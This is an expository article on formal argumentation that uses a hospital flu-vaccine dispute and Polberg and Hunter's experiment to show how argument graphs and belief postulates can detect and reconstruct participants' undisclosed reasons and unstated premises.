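# How formal argumentation systems can handle participants who do not share their knowledge or reasons

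## Argument graphs and the assumption that reasons are shared

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to reason with conflicting information. An argumentation program normally takes the arguments that participants have stated, records which ones count against which others, and works out which ones can be accepted. Researchers have used this approach to model legal reasoning, medical decisions and negotiation between software agents.

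A hospital, for example, is deciding whether its staff should have flu shots. One person says that staff do not need them. Another replies that staff should have the shot because they are constantly exposed to the virus. The first answers that a mask is enough, and the second points out that flu also spreads by touch, which masks do not prevent. Nobody adds anything further. A nurse who has followed the exchange then ticks "disagree" next to the claim that staff should have the shot, but leaves the comment box empty. The stated arguments defend the claim well. A program that uses only those arguments cannot tell whether the nurse is being unreasonable or knows something the others do not.

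### Arguments, attacks and labels

The standard model comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung treated an argument as an abstract entity whose role depends only on its relations to other arguments. An argument graph, also known as an abstract argumentation framework, is a pair (Args, att), where Args is a set of arguments and att is a set of ordered pairs (x, y), read as "x attacks y". The hospital dispute is an adaptation of a dialogue that Polberg and Hunter wrote for an experiment on flu vaccination, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017). It has four arguments:

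- A: Hospital staff do not need flu shots.
- B: Hospital staff are much exposed to the flu virus, so they should have flu shots.
- C: Flu travels only through the air, so a mask suffices and a shot is unnecessary.
- D: Flu also spreads by touch, so a mask does not suffice.

Argument B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A set of arguments defends an argument x if, for every attacker of x, the set contains an argument that attacks that attacker. So {D} defends B, because C is B's only attacker and D attacks C. Similarly, {C} defends A, but D attacks C and nothing attacks D. Being defended by some set is therefore not enough to make an argument acceptable, and deciding which arguments to accept requires a way to evaluate the whole graph at once.

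A labelling does this by giving every argument one of three labels: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, start from the principle that each acceptance and rejection should be explainable by the status of the connected arguments. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out or it has none. It is out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is undecided. A labelling that meets these conditions for every argument is "complete", and some graphs have several. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling that accepts and rejects as few arguments as possible, leaving the rest undecided. Every graph has exactly one grounded labelling.

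For a finite graph, Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, gives a simple procedure. Label in every argument whose attackers are all out, label out every argument that has an attacker in, repeat until nothing changes, and mark the rest undecided. On the flu dispute it runs as follows:

1. Nothing attacks D, so D is in.
2. D attacks C, so C is out.
3. B's only attacker is C, which is out, so B is in.
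4. B attacks A, so A is out.

Dung's definition gives the same result using sets. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Then F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {B, D}, and F({B, D}) = {B, D}. The smallest set that F maps to itself is therefore {B, D}, which contains exactly the arguments that the grounded labelling marks "in".

The procedure's caution shows when two arguments attack each other. Suppose the first speaker had answered D by insisting that touch hardly matters, so that C and D attack each other. Every argument would then have an attacker, so the procedure would have nowhere to start and would leave all four undecided. Two other complete labellings leave no argument undecided, one with B and D in and the other with A and C in. In that graph, a reasonable person could reject B, as the nurse does.

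In the original graph, the nurse cannot justify rejecting B. The grounded labelling is the only complete one there, and it does not label B "out". Baroni and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, admissible labellings, under which a person may abstain on any argument but must be able to justify every "in" and every "out". Even under this standard, the nurse may abstain on B but not reject it, because B can be out only if C is in, C can be in only if D is out, and D has no attacker that could put it out.

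### What an argument contains

The letters in an argument graph omit the internal structure of each argument, which a structured model represents as premises, one or more inference steps, and a claim. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2014) distinguishes strict inferences, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, from defeasible ones, whose premises only create a presumption in its favour. An opponent can attack an uncertain premise, the conclusion of a defeasible step, or the defeasible step itself. They can attack a strict step only through its premises, because anyone who accepts those must accept the conclusion.

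Argument B has the premise that staff are heavily exposed to flu and the claim that they should get shots. The step between them is defeasible, since heavy exposure is normally a reason to get a shot. The nurse could dispute the premise, the step or the claim. Her ward may see hardly any flu. She may accept the exposure but think it gives people who have just had flu no reason to get a shot. Or she may have separate evidence that the shots do not work. An abstract graph would show each of these objections as the same arrow into B, which is enough to compute labels but not to decide what to ask her.

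### Belief, commitment and challenge

A label is calculated from a graph and does not measure what a person thinks. Polberg and Hunter measure that with a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for each argument. Above 0.5 the person believes the argument, below 0.5 she disbelieves it, and at exactly 0.5 she does neither. The degrees come from a probability distribution over sets of arguments, where the belief in x is the total probability of the sets that contain x. If the nurse assigns 0.6 to {A, D}, 0.2 to {B, D} and 0.2 to {D}, she believes D to degree 1, A to degree 0.6, B to degree 0.2 and C to degree 0. She therefore agrees that flu spreads by touch and that a mask will not do, but still disbelieves B.

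A formal dialogue is a sequence of public moves under a protocol, which determines the moves each participant can make at each point. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, lists the common moves in persuasion dialogues: claiming a statement, conceding it, retracting it, giving an argument for it, and challenging it by asking for a reason. A commitment is a statement that a participant is publicly on record as holding and may have to defend. Claiming or conceding a statement adds a commitment, retracting it removes the commitment, and giving an argument also commits the speaker to its premises. Challenging a statement doesn't change the challenger's own commitments.

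Commitments need not match beliefs. Prakken's example is an accused person who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Acceptance can also differ from belief. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives the example of someone who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it.

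There are therefore three separate facts about the nurse and B: B is labelled "in", her degree of belief in it is 0.2, and she has committed herself to rejecting it by ticking "disagree". Her tick is an unexplained opinion, meaning a stated acceptance, rejection or rating of a claim with no reason attached. The obvious next move is to challenge it. Prakken gives two typical replies to a challenge, an argument or a retraction, and leaving the comment box empty provides neither.

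### Three assumptions that fail

An undisclosed argument is one a participant holds and uses but has not put into the discussion. Suppose the nurse holds such an argument, X, that the shots do not help because last winter the staff on her ward who had the shot fell ill as often as the rest. X attacks B, so the grounded labelling now depends on whose arguments and attacks go into the graph.

| What the participant has in mind | D | C | B | A |
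|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C only | absent | in | out | in |
| The four stated arguments | in | out | in | out |
| The four stated arguments, and X attacking B | in | out | out | in |
| The four stated arguments, without the attack from D on C | in | in | out | in |

Three of the four rows make the nurse's answer correct by the very rules that seemed to condemn it.

The rows with a missing or an extra argument break the assumption that the graph contains everything relevant. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and Prakken points out that the model applies equally when the graph holds only some of the arguments that one could construct. In *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*, Caminada and Sakama represent this gap with a universal graph of which each participant knows only a part. One of their examples has the same structure as the flu dispute. One participant knows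 A, B, C and D, and so rejects A. The other has never heard of D but knows an argument E that attacks it, and accepts A. If they pool what they know, E is in, D is out, and A is accepted. The participant who had never heard of D was therefore right about A, and we would have chosen the wrong participant if we had favored whoever knew more of A's chain of attackers.

Caminada and Sakama keep a second assumption, that anyone who knows two arguments agrees on whether one attacks the other. They argue that a person who knows the inner structure of both can check. This is reasonable where speakers spell out their arguments. Polberg and Hunter object that people often leave premises or conclusions implicit, so listeners fill them in differently and see different attacks. In the last row of the table, for example, a nurse who takes it as obvious that staff wear gloves can agree with all of D and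 still not see it as a reason against C, because she reads C as being about protective clothing in general.

Another rule is that an argument with no attacker should be accepted. Dung built his theory on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and D has the last word here only because the exchange stopped. An argument may lack an attacker because it is sound, because nobody present can answer it, or because the one person who can answer it keeps quiet. Polberg and Hunter set out several possible conditions on degrees of belief in unattacked arguments. The strictest requires a belief of 1, a milder one requires at least 0.5, and a system can also leave these beliefs unrestricted. They think the unrestricted option may suit people who have not fully disclosed their opinions or counterarguments.

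A defender of the standard model can reply that it only describes what follows from given arguments and was never meant to predict what people think. This reply has some support from Baroni and colleagues, who warn against treating the abstract theory as self-sufficient because weighing attacks is only one part of modelling argument. But Dung also tied a rational agent's belief in a statement to whether its supporting argument can withstand counterarguments, and the person who runs a staff consultation will want to read the labels as a verdict on flu shots. "B is in" is a true statement about four arguments and three attacks, but it is a poor guide to whether the nurse is wrong and a worse one to whether she will turn up for the shot. Polberg and Hunter make the same point about doctors, who may hold the winning position in a dialogue and still fail to persuade the patient to stop smoking.

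### Four reasons for not disclosing

Often the speaker leaves a point unstated because he takes it for granted, not to hide it. Dung's paper opens with an example, in which a man says that his government cannot negotiate with another because the other does not recognise his. This blames the other side only if the listener supplies an unstated rule, roughly that whoever causes a state of affairs without justification is responsible for it. An argument with such a gap is an enthymeme. The sensible treatment is to fill the gap and check the result with the speaker, and this is also enough for the nurse who assumed gloves.

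Another nurse may be unable to put her reason into words. After twenty winters on the ward, she has the impression that the shots do little, but she has no figures or specific case to cite. If she is challenged repeatedly, she may withdraw a useful view or invent a reason. A system would keep more of what she knows by recording her opinion and how strongly she holds it, or by suggesting arguments in which she might recognise her own reason.

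Privacy is a different problem because the reason may be clear to the person who holds it. A nurse who once had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot could say so in one sentence, but she does not want her colleagues to read it. Her argument may be stronger than any in the graph, at least for her own case. The system has to take her reason into account without displaying it. The gap-filling that helped in the gloves example would do harm here, because it would mean publishing a guess about her health.

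Some people also benefit from withholding their reasons. The nurse may sit on the staff council and be saving her best argument for a later negotiation, or she may have seen ward figures that favour the shot and prefer not to mention them. Polberg and Hunter also note that people in a televised debate may be ambiguous on purpose. Better guesses and gentler questions are of limited use against someone who is trying to win. The moves the protocol permits and what a participant loses by holding back matter more.

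These cases can look the same from outside, with B in, the nurse's belief in it at 0.2, and no recorded attacker that would explain the difference. Asking her is of limited help, because people with different motives can give the same answer. The nurse with the allergy, the council member, and someone embarrassed at having only an impression could all say "I'd rather not go into it." One person can also have two of these motives at once. Treating a private reason as a tactic penalises someone for protecting her medical history, while treating a tactic as a private reason gives someone a veto that nobody can examine. There may also be no hidden argument. Polberg and Hunter found that correct information which is new to people does not necessarily change their beliefs, so the nurse may have read D, found nothing wrong with it, and kept her belief in B at 0.2.

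## Detecting judgements that rest on undisclosed knowledge

The experiment behind the hospital dispute also gives evidence that people judge arguments by knowledge they do not state. Polberg and Hunter tested whether ordinary readers of a dialogue treat its arguments as the theory expects. They asked each reader for ratings, written reasons, and an opinion on which statements counted against which. An analyst can use all three to trace a person's ratings back to the place in the graph where an argument seems to be missing.

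### The experiment

Polberg and Hunter wrote two dialogues using information from the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the British National Health Service. In each dialogue, two fictional people take turns over five steps, and all earlier statements stay visible. Dialogue 1 is about hospital staff and the flu vaccine. Its first three steps introduce arguments A to D. The last two add E, that the vaccine causes flu and so makes healthy people ill, and F, that the vaccine only causes side effects, such as headaches, which people mistake for flu. Dialogue 2 is about whether the flu vaccine is safe for children, and mostly about whether it contains mercury compounds.

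The readers had three tasks at every step. They rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or chose "don't know". They explained each rating in writing and were told to include any reason for disagreement that the dialogue had not mentioned. They also classified each later statement as a good or somewhat good reason for each earlier one, a good or somewhat good reason against it, related to it in a way they could not specify, or unrelated to it. At the end, they marked the statements they had known before the experiment.

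The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Polberg and Hunter received 156 responses and kept the 80 that scored well enough on checks of language, attention and comprehension. Each dialogue had 40 of these responses, and 11 people completed both dialogues, so the 80 responses came from 69 people. Polberg and Hunter told the readers not to look anything up and let them withhold any information they thought too private.

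### How readers saw the dialogues

For each step, Polberg and Hunter had an intended graph containing only the attacks they expected every reader to notice. A reader recovered this graph if she marked all of those attacks as reasons against, whatever other relations she added. The table shows how many of the 40 readers recovered the graph and how many left at least one relation unclassified because they could not say what kind it was.

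| Step | Dialogue 1: recovered the graph | Dialogue 1: left a relation unclassified | Dialogue 2: recovered the graph | Dialogue 2: left a relation unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 27 | 10 | 28 |

The intended graph at step 3 of Dialogue 1 is the same as the four-argument graph of the hospital dispute, and only half of the readers marked all three of its attacks as attacks. Seven of the 40 readers recovered the intended graph at every step of Dialogue 1, and four did so in Dialogue 2. In each dialogue, 36 readers linked all the intended pairs of statements at every step, but readers disagreed about the kind of connection. At the first step of Dialogue 1, 18 people took B as a reason against A and 18 took it as a reason for A, which Polberg and Hunter attribute to initial confusion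 about the task. At later steps most people saw an attack.

Some of the disagreement had a sensible basis. In Dialogue 2, one speaker says that the vaccine contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics, and the other replies that it contains thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The reply contradicts the first speaker only if a preservative is not a stabiliser. Some readers mistook thimerosal for a stabiliser and so could see the reply as support.

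Although the statements were generally not common knowledge, readers' opinions of them hardly changed. In Dialogue 1, 36 of the 40 readers agreed with B at every step and the other four disagreed at every step. Thirty disagreed with A throughout and seven agreed throughout. On average, a reader's rating of a statement changed by less than one step on the scale. In Dialogue 2, seven readers moved at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being undecided about whether the vaccine was safe. Most of the readers whose changes of mind Polberg and Hunter examined in that dialogue had moved towards the false statements about mercury. Some took the news that the children's vaccine no longer contained thimerosal as an admission that thimerosal had been dangerous.

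The most direct sign of undisclosed knowledge is a verdict given without a reason. Some readers, at least once, wrote only that they agreed with a statement, that it was inaccurate, or that they thought it was true. Polberg and Hunter counted such an answer only if the reader had said the information was new to them and the dialogue so far had not given them enough to judge it. Eight readers of Dialogue 1 and five of Dialogue 2 met these conditions, and their opinions changed little or not at all. According to Polberg and Hunter, these readers could not or did not want to give further details.

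That count could be too low or too high. It leaves out anyone who already knew a statement and rejected it without saying why, and anyone who wrote down one reason while relying on another. But it may include people who guessed or were tired of typing, since explaining every rating meant writing 20 explanations for Dialogue 1 and 27 for Dialogue 2. A rating without an explanation is therefore weak evidence of undisclosed knowledge by itself, and it helps to know whether the person's other ratings also suggest a missing reason.

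### Five conditions on belief

To compare the ratings with the theory, Polberg and Hunter turned them into degrees of belief in equal steps, from 1 for "strongly agree" through 5/6 for "agree" down to 1/6 for "disagree" and 0 for "strongly disagree". Both "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know" became 3/6. They then tested these numbers against a list of conditions, which they call postulates. Five of them are needed here. Write P(x) for the degree of belief in argument x:

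- **Rational:** if x attacks y and P(x) > 0.5, then P(y) ≤ 0.5. Anyone who believes an attacker does not believe its target.
- **Protective:** if x attacks y and P(y) > 0.5, then P(x) < 0.5. Anyone who believes an argument disbelieves all its attackers.
- **Discharging:** if P(y) < 0.5, then some attacker x of y has P(x) > 0.5. Anyone who disbelieves an argument believes something that attacks it.
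- **Trusting:** if P(x) < 0.5 for every attacker x of y, then P(y) > 0.5. Anyone who disbelieves all the attackers of an argument believes the argument.
- **Founded:** if nothing attacks y, then P(y) = 1.

Protective is slightly stricter than rational, because it also rules out believing an argument while being undecided about its attacker.

Polberg and Hunter show that if we label every believed argument "in", every disbelieved one "out", and the rest "undecided", the result is an admissible labelling exactly when the beliefs are both protective and discharging. The nurse who rejected B after reading all four arguments respected every attack in the graph, so her beliefs were protective, but they were not discharging because she disbelieved B without believing any argument in the graph that attacks it.

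A gap in the record affects the five conditions differently. Suppose someone's ratings fit all the arguments and attacks she has in mind, but the system has recorded only some of them. Rational and protective constrain each attack separately, and she has every recorded attack in mind, so her ratings still satisfy both conditions. Discharging requires a believed attacker, and the one she relies on may be missing from the record. If it is, she may disbelieve all the recorded attackers, and trusting then requires her to believe an argument she has good reason to reject. Founded can fail when an argument has attackers in her mind but none in the record.

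An incomplete record can therefore make a consistent person fail the discharging, trusting and founded conditions, but not the rational or protective ones. If she fails one of the last two, either the record contains an attack that she does not recognise or her beliefs conflict.

The data fit this pattern. Readers generally satisfied the rational and protective conditions, but less often satisfied the conditions that depend on what else they know. Adherence to the founded condition was also lower because people avoided the ends of the scale, and they satisfied a milder version, which only rules out disbelief in unattacked arguments, much more often.

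Polberg and Hunter then added one argument to the graph each reader had drawn, combining the reasons that reader had written. For example, a reader might have written that the vaccine does cause flu because everyone they know gets very ill after the shot. In Dialogue 1, the extra argument changed the results for discharging, trusting and founded (p = 0.002 for each). It made almost no difference to rational and none to protective.

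The change was in the expected direction, since an extra believed attacker can hardly do anything but help with discharging. The number of people affected is more informative. The p-value of 0.002 matches an exact test on paired scores in which ten scores change, all in the same direction. This means that about a quarter of the readers had written down a reason that filled a gap in their own graph. They had a box to write in and instructions to use it. In an ordinary consultation without such a box, all ten would have seemed to reject arguments for no reason.

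The same comparison suggests that people can fail discharging without hiding anything. Readers satisfied discharging more often on the intended graph than on the graphs they had drawn themselves, and their written reasons closed only part of the difference. They had probably misclassified some relations. Someone who disbelieves A but has mistakenly marked B as a reason *for* A leaves A with no attacker, and so fails discharging.

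### From ratings to a missing argument

Polberg and Hunter suggest that if people mostly satisfy conditions like *rational* but often violate conditions like *discharging*, a system probably lacks some of their personal knowledge and should ask for it. They averaged over readers and steps, but a system can run the same check on one person.

Suppose a participant in the hospital's consultation rates all four arguments. She answers "agree" to A and D and "disagree" to B and C.

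1. Convert the ratings. P(A) = 5/6, P(B) = 1/6, P(C) = 1/6 and P(D) = 5/6.
2. Check each attack. B attacks A, and she believes A but disbelieves B, which is allowed. C attacks B, and she disbelieves both, which is also allowed. D attacks C, and she believes D and disbelieves C. Rational and protective both hold.
3. Look for a believed attacker of each argument she disbelieves. C has one, namely D. B's only attacker is C, which she disbelieves, so discharging fails at B. Trusting fails there too, because someone who disbelieves B's only attacker ought to believe B.
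4. Add a placeholder X that attacks B, give it a degree of belief above 0.5, and check again. B now has a believed attacker, so discharging and trusting hold, and rational and protective still do. The grounded labelling of the enlarged graph has A, D and X in and B and C out, which matches all four of her ratings.

Founded fails before and after step 4 because nothing attacks D, but she rated it 5/6. The failure only means that she ticked "agree" rather than "strongly agree", so the procedure can ignore it.

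The result is useful because it shows which argument her undisclosed reason bears on. She does not dispute that flu spreads by touch, and she does not think a mask is enough, so whatever she has in mind bears on B. It might be the ward's figures from last winter, an allergy, or a belief like that of one reader of Dialogue 1, who wrote that nurses and doctors seem, mysteriously, to be less prone to catching the diseases they treat. X could also stand for several arguments at once.

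However, step 4 does not prove that X exists. A placeholder can explain the rejection of any argument, so a system that treated step 4 as proof would find a hidden reason behind every unsupported rejection, including an accidental click. Steps 1 to 3 show that something needs explaining, and step 4 gives one possible explanation.

The check also misses many undisclosed reasons. If she had agreed with C, her rejection of B would have looked fully explained, even if her real reason was an allergy and had nothing to do with masks. It can't detect someone who accepts B for a private reason, because the graph accepts B too. It may also flag people who are only undecided. Someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" to everything satisfies rational, protective and discharging but fails trusting and founded, perhaps only because they don't know much about flu. Such answers were common in Dialogue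 2, where the statements were more technical and readers couldn't verify them. It therefore seems better to follow up on outright disbelief first and to treat a failure of trusting at 3/6 as a much weaker signal.

### Other explanations for the same ratings

At least four other explanations fit the participant's ratings, and each calls for its own question.

| Explanation | What to ask her | Answer that supports it |
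|---|---|---|
| She misread B | How would you put B in your own words? | Her version makes a different claim |
| She sees attacks that the graph lacks | Do A and D count for B, against it, or neither? | She takes A or D as a reason against B |
| She takes B to mean that staff must have the shot | If nobody were obliged to have it, would the shot still be a good idea for staff? | Yes |
| She made a slip or is inconsistent | Please rate B again (later, and in other words) | Her new rating is above 0.5 |
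| She holds an undisclosed argument | Is there anything not listed here that counts against B for you? | Yes, and the other answers leave her rating of B unexplained |

A different view of the attacks is the explanation to suspect most, because half the readers of these same four arguments did not mark all three attacks as intended. In 10% of the answers about D and B in Dialogue 1, the reader took D as a reason against B. Perhaps these readers thought that if flu spreads by touch, the sensible measure is to wash one's hands. A participant who sees D this way already believes an attacker of B, so her ratings pass every check except founded, with no need to assume an X. Polberg and Hunter propose to represent such differences with a probability distribution over possible graphs, but with a single participant it is simpler to ask which attacks she sees.

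She may also think A counts against B, which is natural because the two claims oppose each other. Since she believes A, discharging would again hold. The experiment could not detect this case because its relation task only covered how later statements bore on earlier ones, so readers could not report that A attacks B. Even with that attack added, the grounded labelling leaves both A and B undecided because they attack each other, and her reasons for preferring A remain unknown. If a builder draws attacks in both directions between opposing claims, the check will stop flagging people like her. It would be better to accept her answer about A and still ask why she prefers it.

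The wording of the claims caused problems in the experiment. Some readers agreed with both A and B, which breaks the rational condition, but their explanations show that they were not confused. One of them read "do not need" as "are not obliged", and thought that flu shots would benefit hospital workers but should not be required. Another reader apparently thought the whole dialogue was about whether hospitals should require vaccination. He disagreed with both A and B at first, agreed with A once C appeared, and kept that view through the later arguments.

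If our participant reads B in this way, she can rate it 1/6 and still think the shot is an excellent idea. She does have an unstated argument, but it is against compulsion, which is not part of B. Polberg and Hunter's wording is only that it "would be good for them" to have the shots. A consultation might well shorten this to "should have flu shots", which makes the misunderstanding more likely.

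It is easier to test for misreading and inconsistency, but harder to rule them out. A participant who can restate B correctly has probably understood it. If she gives B a much higher rating the second time, the first was probably a slip. If she repeats her rating, the result is harder to interpret, because almost everyone in the experiment kept their opinions, whether or not they had given reasons.

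The system should ask the open question about further reasons last. If it asks for a justification first, a participant who merely ticked the wrong box may produce one on the spot. A plain "yes" to the open question is enough for detection, as it indicates that the participant has a further reason without making her describe it. How far the system may press her after that depends on the rules of the dialogue.

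This evidence is tentative. Polberg and Hunter call their study exploratory and its results indicative, a basis for further studies. The sample was small, and they compared 17 conditions across six pairs of graphs for each group of readers, so a few low p-values would turn up by chance. They also did not test whether a failure of discharging identifies the individuals who are holding something back. Testing that would mean running the check on a group of people, putting the questions in the table to those who fail and to a sample of those who pass, and comparing how many in each group have an unstated reason.

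### Other experiments on how people judge arguments

The results of two earlier experiments, both described by Polberg and Hunter, fit the theory better, and the difference seems to lie largely in how much the participants already knew about the subject. In *Behavioural experiments for assessing the abstract argumentation semantics of reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan and colleagues studied whether people return to an argument once somebody has defeated its attacker, which is called "reinstatement". In one of their ten short dialogues, the first argument is that Louis applied the brake and the brake was not faulty, so the car slowed down. The second is that the brake fluid was empty, so the brake was faulty. The third is that the car had just been serviced, so the fluid was not empty. After each argument, participants rated their confidence in the first conclusion on a seven-point scale.

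Confidence fell when the attacker appeared and rose again when the defence appeared, as expected from the labelling procedure. It did not return to its original level, so the attack left some doubt even after it was defeated. The participants did not know Louis or his car, so they had little private knowledge to draw on. The result supports reinstatement when the graph contains nearly everything the reader has to go on, which is not the case in the hospital.

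Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal arguments, preferences, and natural language interfaces to humans* (2014), used more familiar topics: a weather forecast, a political debate, a used-car sale and a romantic relationship. Each had a short version with two conflicting positions and an extended version that cast doubt on the second. In the political debate, a politician argues that a region's citizens would be poorer after independence, and a financial expert produces a document showing that they would not. The extended version adds that researchers have since disputed the document. Each participant read one of the eight texts and chose the first position, chose the second, or said they could not tell.

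Most readers of the short versions sided with the second position, and most readers of the extended versions said they could not tell, which is consistent with the formal theory the experimenters used. However, some people who had read only the short weather text also said they could not tell, and explained that weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate. This is an undisclosed argument of the kind that X stands for, and the experimenters discovered it because they collected explanations as well as choices.

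The numbers from the two studies are hard to compare with those from the flu experiment. Cerutti and colleagues showed each person a single text, so their results do not show that anyone who read the short version would change their mind after reading the extended one. Polberg and Hunter followed the same people through five steps and found that their views changed very little.

*Providing arguments in discussions on the basis of the prediction of human argumentative behavior* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2016) reports results much less favourable to the theory. It compared the arguments people chose with the sets that formal semantics would accept, and a substantial part of the choices did not match. About 78% did meet the basic requirement of not combining arguments that attack each other, which is close to what Polberg and Hunter found for the rational condition. Both experiments, despite their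 different methods, found that people mostly avoid open conflict among the arguments they accept but depart from the theory's further requirements.

We cannot tell how many of the mismatches came from undisclosed reasons. Two of the three main experiments did not let participants explain their choices, and the third used existing material whose writers the researchers could not question. Researchers or annotators made the graphs, which may not have matched what the participants saw. Polberg and Hunter also object that the rules used to evaluate the graphs were out of date. They called for more specialised studies of their own findings, for instance with arguments in random order and outside a dialogue. No direct replication of the flu experiment seems to have appeared.

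### When the ratings show nothing unusual

The procedure above depends on somebody disagreeing with the graph, so it misses a person who holds a decisive fact, doesn't realise that it is decisive or that others lack it, and agrees with everybody else. Social psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group chooses between several options. The facts that all members know favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by combining facts that each member holds alone. According to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between language-model agents, human groups consistently mention and repeat information that several members share more than information only one member has.

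Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran such tasks with people and with groups of language-model agents. In one task, four participants have to choose where to evacuate: North Hill, East Town or West City. They all know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, that both places are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one further fact:

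- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

North Hill is the right answer. The argument against the bridge needs the facts about the river and the dam, and the argument against the tunnel needs the facts about the truck and the fire. Each participant has only half of an undisclosed argument. If they rated the options before talking, their ratings would fit the shared facts, and a check for arguments that a participant disbelieves without believing any attacker would find nothing.

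On three tasks of this kind, the human groups had an accuracy of 0.125 before discussion and 0.385 after it, while people who received all the facts at the outset reached 0.604. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved from 0.008 to 0.233, compared with 0.733 when they had all the facts. Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, and single agents with complete information averaged 80.7%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but neither larger models nor better individual reasoning reliably helped.

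To find where the groups failed, the experimenters also made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. Accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 0.037 to 0.926 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.173 to 0.982 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore reason well enough once they had the facts. General appeals to share were much less effective. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached an accuracy of 0.367 when told that others might know different things, and 0.467 when told to share everything they had. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either, as accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20.

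A short, structured exchange raised GPT-4.1's score on the same 18 tasks from 0.037 to 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.173 to 0.727, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent had to contribute one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

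The hospital could use the same exchange with its staff. If the system questions only those whose ratings fail the check, it will never reach a nurse who agrees with B and knows that this year's vaccine batch spent a night outside the refrigerator. Asking every participant for one relevant fact and one possible objection to the leading view might reach her, though it would make the form longer. However, the evidence for this method comes from language models that had no motive to conceal anything. Staff with private or tactical reasons for withholding information could answer both questions and still leave out what matters.

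Some people do know that they disagree but keep it to themselves, so checking their public ratings can miss the disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a hidden-profile design in which each agent, in every round, gives a private answer that no other agent sees and a public answer for the group. The agent also decides whether to share one of its own documents. A consultation could collect private ratings in the same way and run the discharging check on them. A nurse who publicly agrees with B but privately rates it 1/6 would pass the check on her public answer and fail it on her private one.

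## Reconstructing premises that a speaker left unstated

Much of what people leave out of an argument is common knowledge. Somebody who says "The weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella" does not add that umbrellas keep people dry. Two people who fill in the same missing premise will hardly notice the gap, but a program needs the premise stated explicitly before it can check whether the claim follows or work out which objections count against the argument.

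### Enthymemes and decodings

In logic-based argumentation, a complete argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is a set of premises and α is a claim. The premises must be consistent and entail the claim, and no smaller subset of them may entail it. In an enthymeme, the stated premises do not entail the claim. A decoding is a set of premises that, together with the stated ones, entails the claim.

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give an example about taking an umbrella. Let r stand for "the weather report predicts rain" and u for "you should take an umbrella". On its own, r does not entail u ({r} ⊬ u). Adding the rule r → u ("if the weather report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella") completes the argument, since {r, r → u} ⊢ u.

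Unfortunately, this works for every argument, good or bad, because any claim follows from any premise once we add "if the premise is true, so is the claim". Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) discuss this old objection in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. They treat entailment only as a check that a decoding is complete, and a complete decoding may still misread the speaker.

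The rule r → u also makes it hard for a doubter to say which step they reject. If we write w for "it will rain" and add r → w and w → u instead, someone who distrusts the forecast can reject r → w, and someone with a good raincoat can reject w → u.

*An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) defines decoding more broadly, so that a decoding may also drop stated premises and may itself be imperfect. This suits real speech, where people give several reasons at once, not all relevant to the claim.

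### Two readings of the mask argument

Argument C in the hospital dispute is an enthymeme. Its speaker says that flu travels only through the air, so a mask is enough and a shot is unnecessary. He does not say whether he means enough to protect the staff or their patients.

| | Staff reading | Patient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stated premise | Flu travels only through the air | Flu travels only through the air |
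| Added premise | If so, a mask stops staff catching flu from patients | If so, a mask stops staff giving flu to patients |
| Added premise | If a mask does that, staff do not need the shot | If a mask does that, staff do not need the shot |
| An objection to it | Staff also catch flu at home, where nobody wears a mask | Staff who have flu stay off work and leave the ward short |

The objection about catching flu at home does not weaken the patient reading, because a nurse who caught flu from her children still wears a mask at work. The objection about staff shortages has little force against the staff reading, because on that reading masked staff do not catch flu at work.

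The choice of reading can change the labels. Suppose D is absent because nobody has mentioned touch, and somebody points out that staff catch flu at home. On the staff reading this attacks C, so C is out and B is in. On the patient reading there is no attack, so C is in and B is out. Once D is in the graph, C is out on either reading, because D denies the premise they share. A system can compare the labels under both readings first, and ask the speaker which one was meant only if the labels differ.

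### How shared knowledge produces the gap

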